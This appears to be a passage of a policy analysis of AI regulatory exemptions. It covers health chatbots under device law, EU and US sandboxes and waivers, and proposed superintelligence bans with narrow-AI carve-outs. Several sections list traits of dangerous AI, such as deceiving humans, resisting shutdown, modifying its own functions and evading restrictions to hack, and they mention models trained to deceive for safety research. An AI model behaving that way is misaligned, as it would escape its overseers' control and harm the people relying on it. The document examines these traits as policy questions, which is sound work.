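| Consumer health version that explains records and test results | Depends on the claims; a device if the maker intends it to help diagnose or treat the user | Cannot use the decision-support exemption, because its users are patients; the maker relies on having no medical intent or on the wellness exclusion |
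| Tool that recommends treatments to doctors and shows its sources | Normally a device, and high-risk from August 2028 | Exempt if it meets the four conditions |
| Program that reads X-rays | A device, and high-risk from August 2028 | A device under FDA rules |

The American exemption therefore sensibly favours tools for doctors, who can judge a recommendation, over tools for patients, who often cannot. Yet a company that sells to patients can stay outside device law by making more modest claims about its product. The FDA may look beyond the label to a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as it did with Whoop. An invitation to upload test results would be relevant evidence that a product is a medical device, though explaining a result in plain language is not diagnosis.

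In the EU, the maker's claim also affects who supervises the product. Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except those related to Annex I products, which national authorities supervise. If such a company says its chatbot is not a medical device, the chatbot is therefore supervised by an office that specialises in AI rather than by authorities that know medicine. A hospital that offers the same chatbot to its patients for diagnosis gives it a medical purpose and may take on the manufacturer's duties.

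Chatbots have become less likely to include medical disclaimers in their answers. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on the same health questions and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent to just under 1 percent. Few users read terms of service, so most don't see the maker's claim that the product is not for diagnosis.

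### How often health chatbots go wrong

Tests of a model alone can be misleading about how well it helps the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full descriptions, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, and they did no better than the control group at either task. Users left out important details and did not always recognise the right suggestion among several.

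That experiment used models from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge and may generate better questions, but lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, since the 2024 models identified most of the conditions on their own. The participants were also role-playing, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote 60 cases in 21 areas of medicine and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which produced 960 answers. The product handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but it understated the urgency of 52 percent of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. In some, it advised a patient who needed an emergency department to see a doctor within a day or two. The cases were written for the test and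 chosen partly to be difficult, so this is not the error rate for ordinary users. A regulator would still want a company to find this kind of failure before release.

Neither study measures how many people health chatbots have helped or harmed overall. Many users have no doctor to ask, and some will seek care sooner because of a chatbot's answer. Requiring device certification for every general chatbot that can discuss symptoms would probably lead companies to block health questions. Each new model would also have to wait for a notified body or the FDA to review it.

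The manufacturers' argument about double regulation does not apply to these products, however, because no medical regulator examines them. A lighter duty would fit better. Once a company offers a health version of its chatbot, or knows that many people use the chatbot for medical advice, the law could require it to test the product with ordinary users, publish how often the product misses emergencies and report serious harm. Lawmakers could use Utah's test of what a reasonable person would believe to determine when that duty begins, so that a company could not avoid it with a disclaimer.

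## Exemptions granted on request: sandboxes, waivers and fast tracks

Companies can claim most of the exemptions described so far without approval, but they have to apply for a sandbox, waiver or fast track. An official then decides whether to grant it, usually with conditions and an end date. This makes abuse easier to detect, but companies have to wait, and a careless or overworked official can approve a bad application.

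### Sandboxes and field tests in the EU

Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation in 2016, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). To join one under the EU AI Act, a provider applies to a national authority. Under *Article 58*, the authority must answer within three months, and small firms pay nothing except exceptional costs. When the agreed tests end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence when it has its product assessed for sale. The Act sets no maximum period, and the authority can grant extensions.

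*Article 57* of the EU AI Act protects a company in a sandbox from administrative fines under the Act if the company keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The high-risk requirements still apply. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, helped supervise the system and gave guidance, the company is also protected from fines under the law that regulator enforces. The company must still compensate anyone the experiment harms, and the authority can suspend the tests if there is no way to reduce a serious risk.

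Companies may reuse some personal data in a sandbox for projects in the public interest. One condition, which WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging, is that the processing may not lead to decisions that affect the people whose data is used. A hospital could therefore develop a triage system on old patient records, but it could not use that processing to decide how to treat the same patients.

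A company can also test a high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, under the same rules on test plans and consent that limit the research exemption. If the authority does not respond to the test plan within 30 days, the company can treat it as approved, unless national law requires an express decision, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60* explains. The test can last six months and can be extended once for six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

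In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five other member states were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not communicated any plans. Spain's sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to write compliance guidelines, which it published in December 2025. Member states originally had until August 2026 to set up a sandbox, but the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2027.

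Companies also have little reason to hurry into a sandbox. The main legal benefit is protection from fines, and the high-risk rules that could lead to most of those fines do not start until December 2027. Until then, a sandbox mainly offers free advice, which may be very useful to a start-up without a lawyer but less so to a large company that can pay for its own.

Marcelin warns that companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. Article 58 strengthens this incentive because participation in one member state's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. The Commission's rules on how sandboxes operate could reduce differences between countries' sandboxes, but they cannot increase staffing at small authorities.

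### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill that would go much further than the EU's scheme. Congress has not passed it. The bill, listed in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would let companies request relief from federal regulations themselves. Any person or company under federal jurisdiction could apply if it had a US business or planned to establish one within 180 days of signing an agreement. The bill does not restrict eligibility by company size or model capability.

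Under the bill, an applicant could ask an agency to waive or modify almost any of its rules, including rules that Congress had ordered it to write, but could not ask it to waive or modify a statute. The bill covers products that use AI "in whole or in part", and it also covers production methods. A meat-packing plant that ran its line with AI could therefore ask for relief from an inspection rule, though the agency would probably refuse.

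Reason Foundation's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes federal regulatory sandbox to encourage AI innovation, development* offers a more attractive example, a device that analyses heart images and could improve each time it received data from more patients. Suppose its maker wants to update the software more often than an FDA rule allows:

1. The maker applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, naming the rule and explaining why the benefits outweigh the risks.
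2. The office forwards the application to the FDA within 14 days. The FDA has 90 days to decide and can request 30 more.
3. If the FDA misses the deadline, the office's director presumes that it does not object and may proceed.
4. If the FDA refuses, the maker can appeal to the director, who has 60 days to respond and can approve the waiver anyway.
5. The waiver takes effect when the maker signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks.

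The waiver would last two years. The director would have to renew it on request, up to four times, unless circumstances had materially changed or the maker had broken the agreement and failed to correct the breach. A waiver could last ten years, which is long for a temporary exemption in a field that changes every few months. It might also achieve less than the maker hoped, because some FDA device requirements come from statutes.

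The company would still have to report harm within 72 hours, submit regular reports and tell customers on a public website that the product was a test. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for damages. But as long as the company kept to its agreement, no agency could penalise it for breaking a waived rule.

| | EU sandbox | EU real-world test | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gains | Guidance and protection from fines | Permission to try a high-risk system on people before release | Freedom from named federal rules |
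| If the authority does not answer | No automatic approval | Approval after 30 days, unless national law says otherwise | Presumed consent after 90 days, or 120 with an extension |
| Duration | Depends on the project | Six months, plus six | Two years, renewable up to ten |

Cruz told a Senate hearing that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people who make or use AI would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else, FedScoop reported. That is accurate for statutes, private lawsuits and every rule outside the waiver, but not for the waived rule itself, which the bill is meant to let the applicant stop following.

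Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026), by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner, calls the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. Two provisions support that description. First, the director could apply for waivers on the government's own initiative, and anyone who met the conditions could then use them, so what began as a test for one company could exempt a whole industry. Second, an exemption could lead to the rule's permanent removal, because the director would send Congress a yearly list of rules to amend or repeal, and the Senate could vote on it without the 60 votes most bills need to advance.

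The bill would also limit agencies to considering risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and "economic damage", which it defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. A system that wrongly refused people loans would not obviously cause such damage, although an agency might consider the refusals unfair.

The James Madison Institute, which supports the bill, compares the process to clinical trials and defends the 90-day rule as a way to prevent bureaucratic gridlock. The comparison has some merit, because a company can normally begin a US drug trial 30 days after applying if the FDA does not object. But the FDA can halt a trial whenever it finds an unreasonable risk, and patients must consent before they take part, whereas customers under Cruz's bill would get a notice on a website. Steptoe's *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could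 significantly advance deployment of AI* observes that the only express ground for revoking a waiver would be a breach of the agreement, with at least 30 days to fix it. If a product turned out to be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw when writing the agreement, the director might have to wait until the renewal date to end the waiver.

Steptoe expects both applicants and their competitors to challenge decisions in court. The bill lists agency decisions, renewals and revocations among the actions that courts can review. It does not clearly list waivers that go through because an agency did not respond or because the director overruled it, although these most need review. Congress could fix much of this by treating an agency's silence as a refusal and letting the agency suspend a waiver when it finds serious harm.

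### AI test projects in finance

A narrower proposal reached the Senate floor as part of a cryptocurrency bill, the Clarity Act. Section 509 would require six federal financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to set up "AI innovation labs", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). Banks and other regulated firms could apply to test AI projects without "unnecessary or unduly burdensome" regulation or enforcement, starting a year after the bill became law. A bipartisan group had already proposed similar labs in a separate bill.

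In a letter of 31 July 2026, 78 civil rights, labour and consumer groups asked the Senate to remove the section. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that the groups accepted that AI can detect fraud and widen access to financial products, but wanted it to keep the same legal obligations as other financial technology. Supporters answered that labs would give businesses flexibility while regulators evaluated the risks.

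The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that firms could seek waivers from any rule a financial regulator has issued, including rules on privacy and civil rights. A lender might then test a system on real applicants without telling those it rejected why. Jina John, the group's senior policy counsel on AI, said companies already had "plenty of freedom to do basic research on AI".

A firm would need an agency's permission to run these experiments, so the ACLU goes too far in claiming that they would take place "without transparency or oversight". But its example is serious, because applicants who never learn why they were refused can hardly discover that a model discriminated against them. Waiving the notice would therefore also weaken their right to sue. An agency could let a lender skip some documentation during a test, but it should not waive the rules that let people find out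 they have been harmed.

On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the Clarity Act, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that all Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Most of the dispute was about cryptocurrency, so the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on AI labs. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the bill could pass before the new Congress in January, according to *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026).

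### A two-page form for specialised systems

Cruz's bill and section 509 would lift existing rules, whereas a fast track is part of a stricter system in which developers need permission before they start. *Model Legislation* (2024), published in April 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed such a system. No member of Congress had sponsored the draft when it appeared. A new federal agency would have classified AI systems by how dangerous their capabilities were, using training compute as an initial guide. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would initially have had no restrictions. Those above that threshold would have faced monthly tests, and the most capable would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

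The fast track was meant to exempt harmless specialised systems from these requirements. Their developers would have filled in a form of less than two pages and paid no fee. *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's point-by-point review of the draft, lists the draft's examples of such systems, including self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for locating mineral deposits, search engines and image generators.

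Mowshowitz objects that most of these categories describe what people use a system for, while the danger depends on what the system can do. A search engine built on a large language model might help someone write malware, while a weather model trained only on atmospheric data could not. Both would use the same two-page form, and the agency would treat them alike unless it asked what kind of model each one used. Mowshowitz suspects that the drafters mainly had small fine-tuning jobs in mind, such as adapting an existing model to recommend films, and agrees that the agency should not bother those developers.

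The draft did specify an event that would end a permission. A training permit covered a particular system, and a developer who wanted to add features outside that permit had to apply again. This rule would have applied to a forecasting tool that later gained a general chatbot, though Mowshowitz found it unclear what counted as a feature. If even a new button counted, the agency would soon have to review thousands of applications for trivial changes.

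### Results from working schemes

Britain's financial sandbox has the longest record. In its first year the Financial Conduct Authority received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms ran tests. About 90 percent of the firms in the first group then moved towards a wider launch. Marcelin cites studies that found less legal uncertainty and more venture investment in financial technology where sandboxes existed. But the regulator had chosen promising firms, so many might have succeeded anyway.

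Utah was the first US state to try this for AI in general. Its AI Policy Act, which took effect on 1 May 2024 (*Utah and Colorado Have New Artificial Intelligence Laws*, 2024), created an office that can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for teenagers, signed an early one. The office also studied AI in mental health more broadly, and that work contributed to Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots. Cruz's bill, by contrast, is designed mainly to find rules to remove.

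In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could renew that class on its own. This is a good condition because the exemption grows only as evidence accumulates. But reviewing 250 renewals would reveal common errors much more reliably than rare ones. If the system made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the first 250 would have about a 78 percent chance of containing none.

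Texas opened a sandbox under a law that took effect in January 2026. A company can test AI systems in it for up to 36 months. During that time, the attorney general cannot punish the company for breaking a waived state law, but the AI law's own bans still apply. No project has had time to run its full term, so it is not yet known whether companies in the Texas sandbox comply with the ordinary rules when their permission expires.

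### Methyl bromide and the shrinking exemption

The best record of what happens when exemptions actually expire comes from outside AI. Farmers used methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required developed countries to stop producing and importing the gas by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the treaty's members approved.

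Growers applied to their own government, which requested a specific number of tonnes for a particular crop. A committee of experts reviewed the request, and the treaty's members decided together, normally for one year at a time. The government had to show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt the market and that growers had no feasible alternative. It also had to show that the growers were minimising emissions and that someone was working on a replacement.

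| Year | Critical uses approved for the United States (tonnes, approximate) |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 |
| 2008 | 5,360 |
| 2011 | 2,060 |
| 2014 | 440 |
| 2016 | 235 |
| 2017 | 0 |

The amounts shrank because growers found other fumigants, better plastic sheeting and different growing methods, and because each new request had to explain why these alternatives would not work. But the first US allowance was more than a third of what the country had used in 1991, even though American companies held large stocks from before the ban. When an environmental group sued over this, a federal appeals court held in 2006 that the treaty members' later decisions were not binding law in US courts.

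A second exemption in the same treaty shows how much the yearly review mattered. Countries may use methyl bromide to treat goods for quarantine and shortly before export, without limit and without the other members' approval. World consumption for these purposes has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Part of the difference is that quarantine treatments are harder to replace, but governments were also under much less pressure to replace them.

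An AI regulator could copy the burden of proof by requiring a company that wants to renew a waiver to show that it still cannot comply with the ordinary rule, and what it has done over the past year to change that. Cruz's bill does the reverse, since the director must normally renew waivers. The regulator could also narrow a waiver each year, for example by limiting the number of customers or the decisions the system may make alone.

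The tonnage limit is much harder to apply to AI. Methyl bromide is used up when a farmer applies it, but a company can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow, and one copy may do more harm than a million others. Only a few firms produced or imported the chemical, so governments could count it at the factory or the border. The treaty's members had also agreed to phase out methyl bromide, whereas the designers of AI sandboxes hope that the products will succeed. For a heart scanner or a lending model, the gap between what the product does and what the law requires ought to shrink each year.

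## Bans and pauses that spare narrow or beneficial AI

A ban depends much more on its exemptions than a disclosure law does. If California's frontier law covers a harmless model by mistake, the developer has to write an unnecessary report, but a ban with the same mistake would stop anyone from building the model. Officials can't fix a badly drafted exemption with a waiver or a fast track unless the ban allows for them.

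Legislators introduced two bans on superintelligence in September 2026, one in the US Congress and one in the UK Parliament. Superintelligence means AI that would surpass people across most kinds of thinking. The sponsors say they want to keep AI's benefits for medicine and science, but they rely mainly on definitions to do so. Anything outside the definitions would stay legal. The sponsors hope this includes most narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or field, such as predicting protein structures or the weather.

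### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill, S. 5493, on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

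The words "broad range" protect narrow AI. A program that predicts protein structures better than any biologist is superhuman at only one task, so it falls outside the first definition. General-purpose models get much less protection, because a system only has to match people to be covered, and the best models already match them in many kinds of written work. A court might decide that "broad" means nearly everything people can do, but the summary does not specify this.

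The bill also bans any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six such traits. Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and mentions another, getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

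A narrow system can have one of these traits, so the precursor list can remove the protection that the first definition gives to narrow AI. A model that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a toxin. A security company's tool for finding software flaws might be able to break into computers. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive people in order to study how deception arises and how to detect it, and those models would have a banned trait.

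The prohibition covers developing, possessing, funding and deploying these systems, and it expressly includes internal deployment. It would therefore close the gap the EU AI Act leaves for models used only inside the company that built them. But "possess" could cover a university with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and "fund" could cover a charity that pays for the university's research.

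The pause on advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level department was running and had set rules for safe development and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans before development and need final approval before public release. The summary gives no end date and does not define "advanced". A new department can open quickly (Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, and it opened in March 2003), but writing rules for a whole industry usually takes longer.

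Individuals who violated the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

Roll Call reported that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". He is right that some systems would be spared, since spam filters, scan readers and weather models generally have none of the listed traits. But the summary contains no exemption for medicine, narrow systems or safety research, so a medical purpose would not protect a model that had one of those traits. For example, a hospital that uses a leading general-purpose model to summarise patient records could lose access to it because the model can also hack.

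According to the summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. If a developer could remove such a capability reliably, it might be able to keep the rest of the model in use. Congress would need to write an exception into the ban on possession so that the developer could legally keep the model while repairing it.

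### Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that he told the Commons "AI is the crucial technology of the 21st century" and said it promised great benefits for science and medicine. He saw superintelligence as different because it would act for itself and resist attempts to shut it down.

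The campaign group ControlAI drew up the bill and published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, though the text introduced in September may differ. The draft counts a system as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, get around or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

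No program that reads scans or forecasts floods could do that. But as in the American bill, further rules cover what might come before superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four "precursor skills": attacking computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. Anyone who deliberately worked to materially improve one of these skills would commit the main offence, punishable by up to life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the model, its training data and every copy destroyed.

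The draft has no exemption for narrow AI, medicine or safety research. It also rules out some defences to the intentional offence, namely that the work was meant to produce benefits "of any kind", followed a voluntary safety code or was a by-product of other research. There is good reason to reject a defence based on good intentions. Nearly every AI company says its work will benefit people, so the defence would protect all of them.

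Three features of the drafting do the work of exemptions:

- A system has a precursor skill only if it can exercise the skill "independently", without meaningful human direction. A chemistry program that answers a scientist's questions would normally be outside the definition, while an agent that designed and ordered a dangerous compound by itself would be inside it.
- The offence concerns improvement. A model that can already hack does not become illegal to use, but making it materially better at hacking does.
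- The precautions that the Home Secretary imposes on developers must be proportionate to the risk that their work will improve a precursor skill. A company that trains tumour detectors could therefore have little or nothing to do.

The second feature makes the British draft less restrictive for users than the American bill. The draft bans deploying or operating a superintelligence, but not possessing or using a lesser model that has a precursor skill. Offences also depend on activities in the United Kingdom, so a British hospital could keep using a model that an American company had trained in the United States. The Home Secretary could still order the hospital to stop if the model's skills threatened national security. Such an order would last up to six months at a time, and the Home Secretary would have to consider its effect on lawful activities and whether a less restrictive measure would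 be enough.

Developers of general-purpose models would have a harder time. A model that improves at programming usually improves at hacking too, and the draft requires precautions against such "transferable gains". It also covers recklessness. If a company's work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and the company would have to show that it had considered that risk properly. Some companies might manage this by filtering their training data. Others would probably stop training new general-purpose models in Britain.

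A separate offence covers automated AI research. Suppose a hospital's research unit has an AI agent spend a month improving a tumour detector by choosing designs and training new versions. The draft describes automated AI research broadly enough that this could qualify, even though it would bring nobody closer to superintelligence. The hospital would avoid the offence if a person specified or approved the agent's aims and methods before each material stage. This condition is sensible but open to abuse, because the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement for precursor skills but not for automated research. A company might argue that a manager who approved hundreds of designs without reading them had satisfied the law.

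Unlike the EU AI Act, the draft makes no exception for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, because its prohibitions bind the Crown. The prohibitions would therefore apply to testers at the AI Security Institute. Testing a model's hacking skills would not normally improve them, but testers sometimes train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become, and they would then risk committing the main offence.

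*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government said the bill was not the right approach. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. The second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was set for 13 November. Apparently no debate took place, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Backbenchers' bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. The American bill also has poor prospects because it conflicts with the Trump administration's policy, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

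### A draft treaty and a proposal with tiers

Researchers outside government have written more detailed proposals that address narrow AI directly. In November 2025, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit training compute and verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

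The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. A run of that size would cost about $1.4 million under the chip price assumptions used earlier. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations could go ahead under monitoring, and smaller runs would not face these limits. Developers could add at most 10^23 operations of further training to an existing model. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

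These limits would spare most, but not all, narrow AI, whatever its purpose. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, just over the limit. For such cases, the draft lets the treaty's governing body authorise exceptions in fields it considers safe, and gives medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations as examples. A developer would need permission, as with a waiver, but the permission would cover one project and the default would remain a ban.

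Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, including work on better training algorithms and on methods that would make the agreement harder to verify. The compute limit would fail without these restrictions. If algorithms improve about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^25 today. But a more efficient way to train language models may also work for medical models, so the research rules could slow narrow AI that the compute limit allows. The research rules are also much harder to enforce than the compute limit, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's notes.

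In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. He proposes rules that become stricter as a system combines more of them.

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | Nothing |
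| One | Nothing | Requirements that depend on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration | Evidence that the risk of major harm is low, and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Stricter evidence, including that people can control the system and shut it down |
| Any model that also exceeds a compute cap | Banned until countries agree to lift the cap | Banned |

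The cap on training is 10^27 operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft agreement, and a second cap limits how fast a model can run. Aguirre would also make developers of systems with all three properties liable for harm regardless of fault, and give makers of weaker or narrower tools more protection from liability.

Under this scheme, a protein predictor is highly intelligent but neither general nor autonomous, so it gets light treatment regardless of how much good or harm people expect from it. A self-driving car is autonomous and skilled, but only at driving. The scheme fits the stated aims of the two bills' sponsors better than the bills' own texts do.

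The properties are harder to measure than compute, however, and autonomy is easy to add. A company could register a general-purpose model that only answers questions, and a customer could connect it to a browser, a bank account and a program that keeps giving it new tasks. The customer's system would have all three properties even though the model had not changed. Aguirre's tiers would need a rule like the EU's for customers who turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one.

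### Four projects under the four texts

The differences are easier to see with examples. The American column assumes that a court would apply the precursor list literally.

| Project | US bill | ControlAI's draft | Draft agreement | Aguirre's tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model that finds tumours in scans | Legal | Legal | Legal | Light rules |
| A protein-design model trained with 1.07 × 10^24 operations | Banned if it helps with biological weapons | Legal if scientists direct it | Banned without an exception | Light rules |
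| A hospital's use of a leading general-purpose model that already exists | Probably banned | Legal, unless the Home Secretary intervenes | Can continue if the application is safe | Two properties, or three if it works as an agent |
| A small model trained to deceive, for safety research | Probably banned | Probably legal, unless it learns to manipulate people into serious harm | Depends on the research rules | Few or no rules |

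Only the tumour detector passes all four without difficulty. The American bill is the harshest on the hospital and the safety researchers, largely because it bans any system with a given trait, regardless of how strong the trait is or who controls the system. The draft agreement is harshest on the protein model because that model is large.

### Objections and replies

Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the American bill already covers today's models. The sponsors said in September that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities among its traits. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with AI's help, strengthens the objection. People might dispute whether a doubling is "great" acceleration, but Schlangen notes that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

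This reading of the bill is convincing. Whether covering current models is a fault depends on what the sponsors want. Sanders told reporters that if AI companies' leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. People who think current models are already too dangerous will not mind a definition that includes them. But a bill that covers those models should provide for the people who rely on them, for instance by giving hospitals a year to replace them, and its sponsors should not reassure the public that it applies only to future systems.

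Schlangen also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters most for narrow AI, because a biology laboratory that never tested whether its model could help with weapons might have been reckless, and its staff could face prison for a tool they built to find antibiotics. The ControlAI draft partly addresses this by giving individuals a defence if they show that they did not intend to take part in banned work, could not reasonably have known about it and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. It also requires a scheme to protect people who report accidents. However, the offences would start after three months and the government would have six to set up the scheme, so a scientist who found a problem in between would take a considerable risk by reporting it.

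A more basic legal difficulty is that a ban on superintelligence prohibits an outcome. To convict someone of building a system that could defeat the armed forces, prosecutors would have to prove that it had this ability without letting it try. If they waited for clear proof, the courts might no longer be functioning. A company could also truthfully say that it did not know what its model would be able to do until training had finished.

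Both bills therefore add precursors, which officials can test for earlier. A definition based on the final outcome spares almost everything but is nearly impossible to enforce in time. Adding precursors makes the definition enforceable, but they also occur in useful systems, so it covers antibiotics research and computer security. Officials can apply a compute limit before anyone knows what a model can do, because they only have to count operations, but it is a crude way to tell a protein model from a chatbot.

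The objection most people will care about is the likely loss of medical progress. Under the ControlAI draft and the draft agreement, doctors and scientists could generally keep the models they have, so patients would lose only what better models would have added. Under the American bill, doctors and scientists might lose current models as well. Sobel replies in The House's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that if developers build superintelligence with methods like today's, "nobody will control it once it exists", so no one could use it as a tool for medicine or anything else. If Sobel is right, the benefits of superintelligence itself are not a real loss. But the reply does not cover models between today's and superintelligence, which could bring most of the medical gains and which the precursor rules would also stop.

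A permanent ban would still prohibit such systems even if researchers one day learned how to control them. The American summary includes a way to end the pause but not the ban, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift the ban. Supporters can reasonably answer that an elected legislature should make a decision of this size, and that companies would lobby any agency with the power to make it. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, call their target "premature" superintelligence, and Aguirre would let countries agree to raise the cap. Both designs would give safety researchers a goal, but governments might still lift the limits too early.

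A national ban also cannot stop work abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Sobel accepts that the British bill alone may not produce such an agreement, but argues that it would force the government to confront the threat. Both bills would require their governments to seek a worldwide ban. Until one exists, the projects that a precursor definition was written for could move to another country, and so could a narrow AI company that the definition covered by accident.

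### Narrower proposals from autumn 2026

Other proposals that autumn would slow or control frontier development without banning a whole class of systems. Casar told a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Such a bill could spare medical products and existing chatbots because it would cover only how companies build the next model. But when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to S. 5493, which Schlangen says uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A separate bill would have to distinguish an AI system that redesigns itself from one that tunes a tumour detector. The British draft's requirement that a human approve each stage is a possible starting point.

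The limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed in November would spare models that read medical scans or forecast the weather without needing an exemption, because these models don't predict text. But the limits would hold back better general-purpose models for hospitals as much as for everyone else.

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government refused to support Sobel's ban but was "exploring" targeted action on national security risks. Sobel has also proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would create a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

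A shutdown power affects no system until an official uses it, so it restricts narrow AI much less than a ban does. But it does little to protect people who depend on a general-purpose model that is ordered shut down. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, any hospital or laboratory using them lost access along with everyone else. A shutdown law could let such users keep a restricted version for a few weeks, unless the danger came from the model's continued operation.

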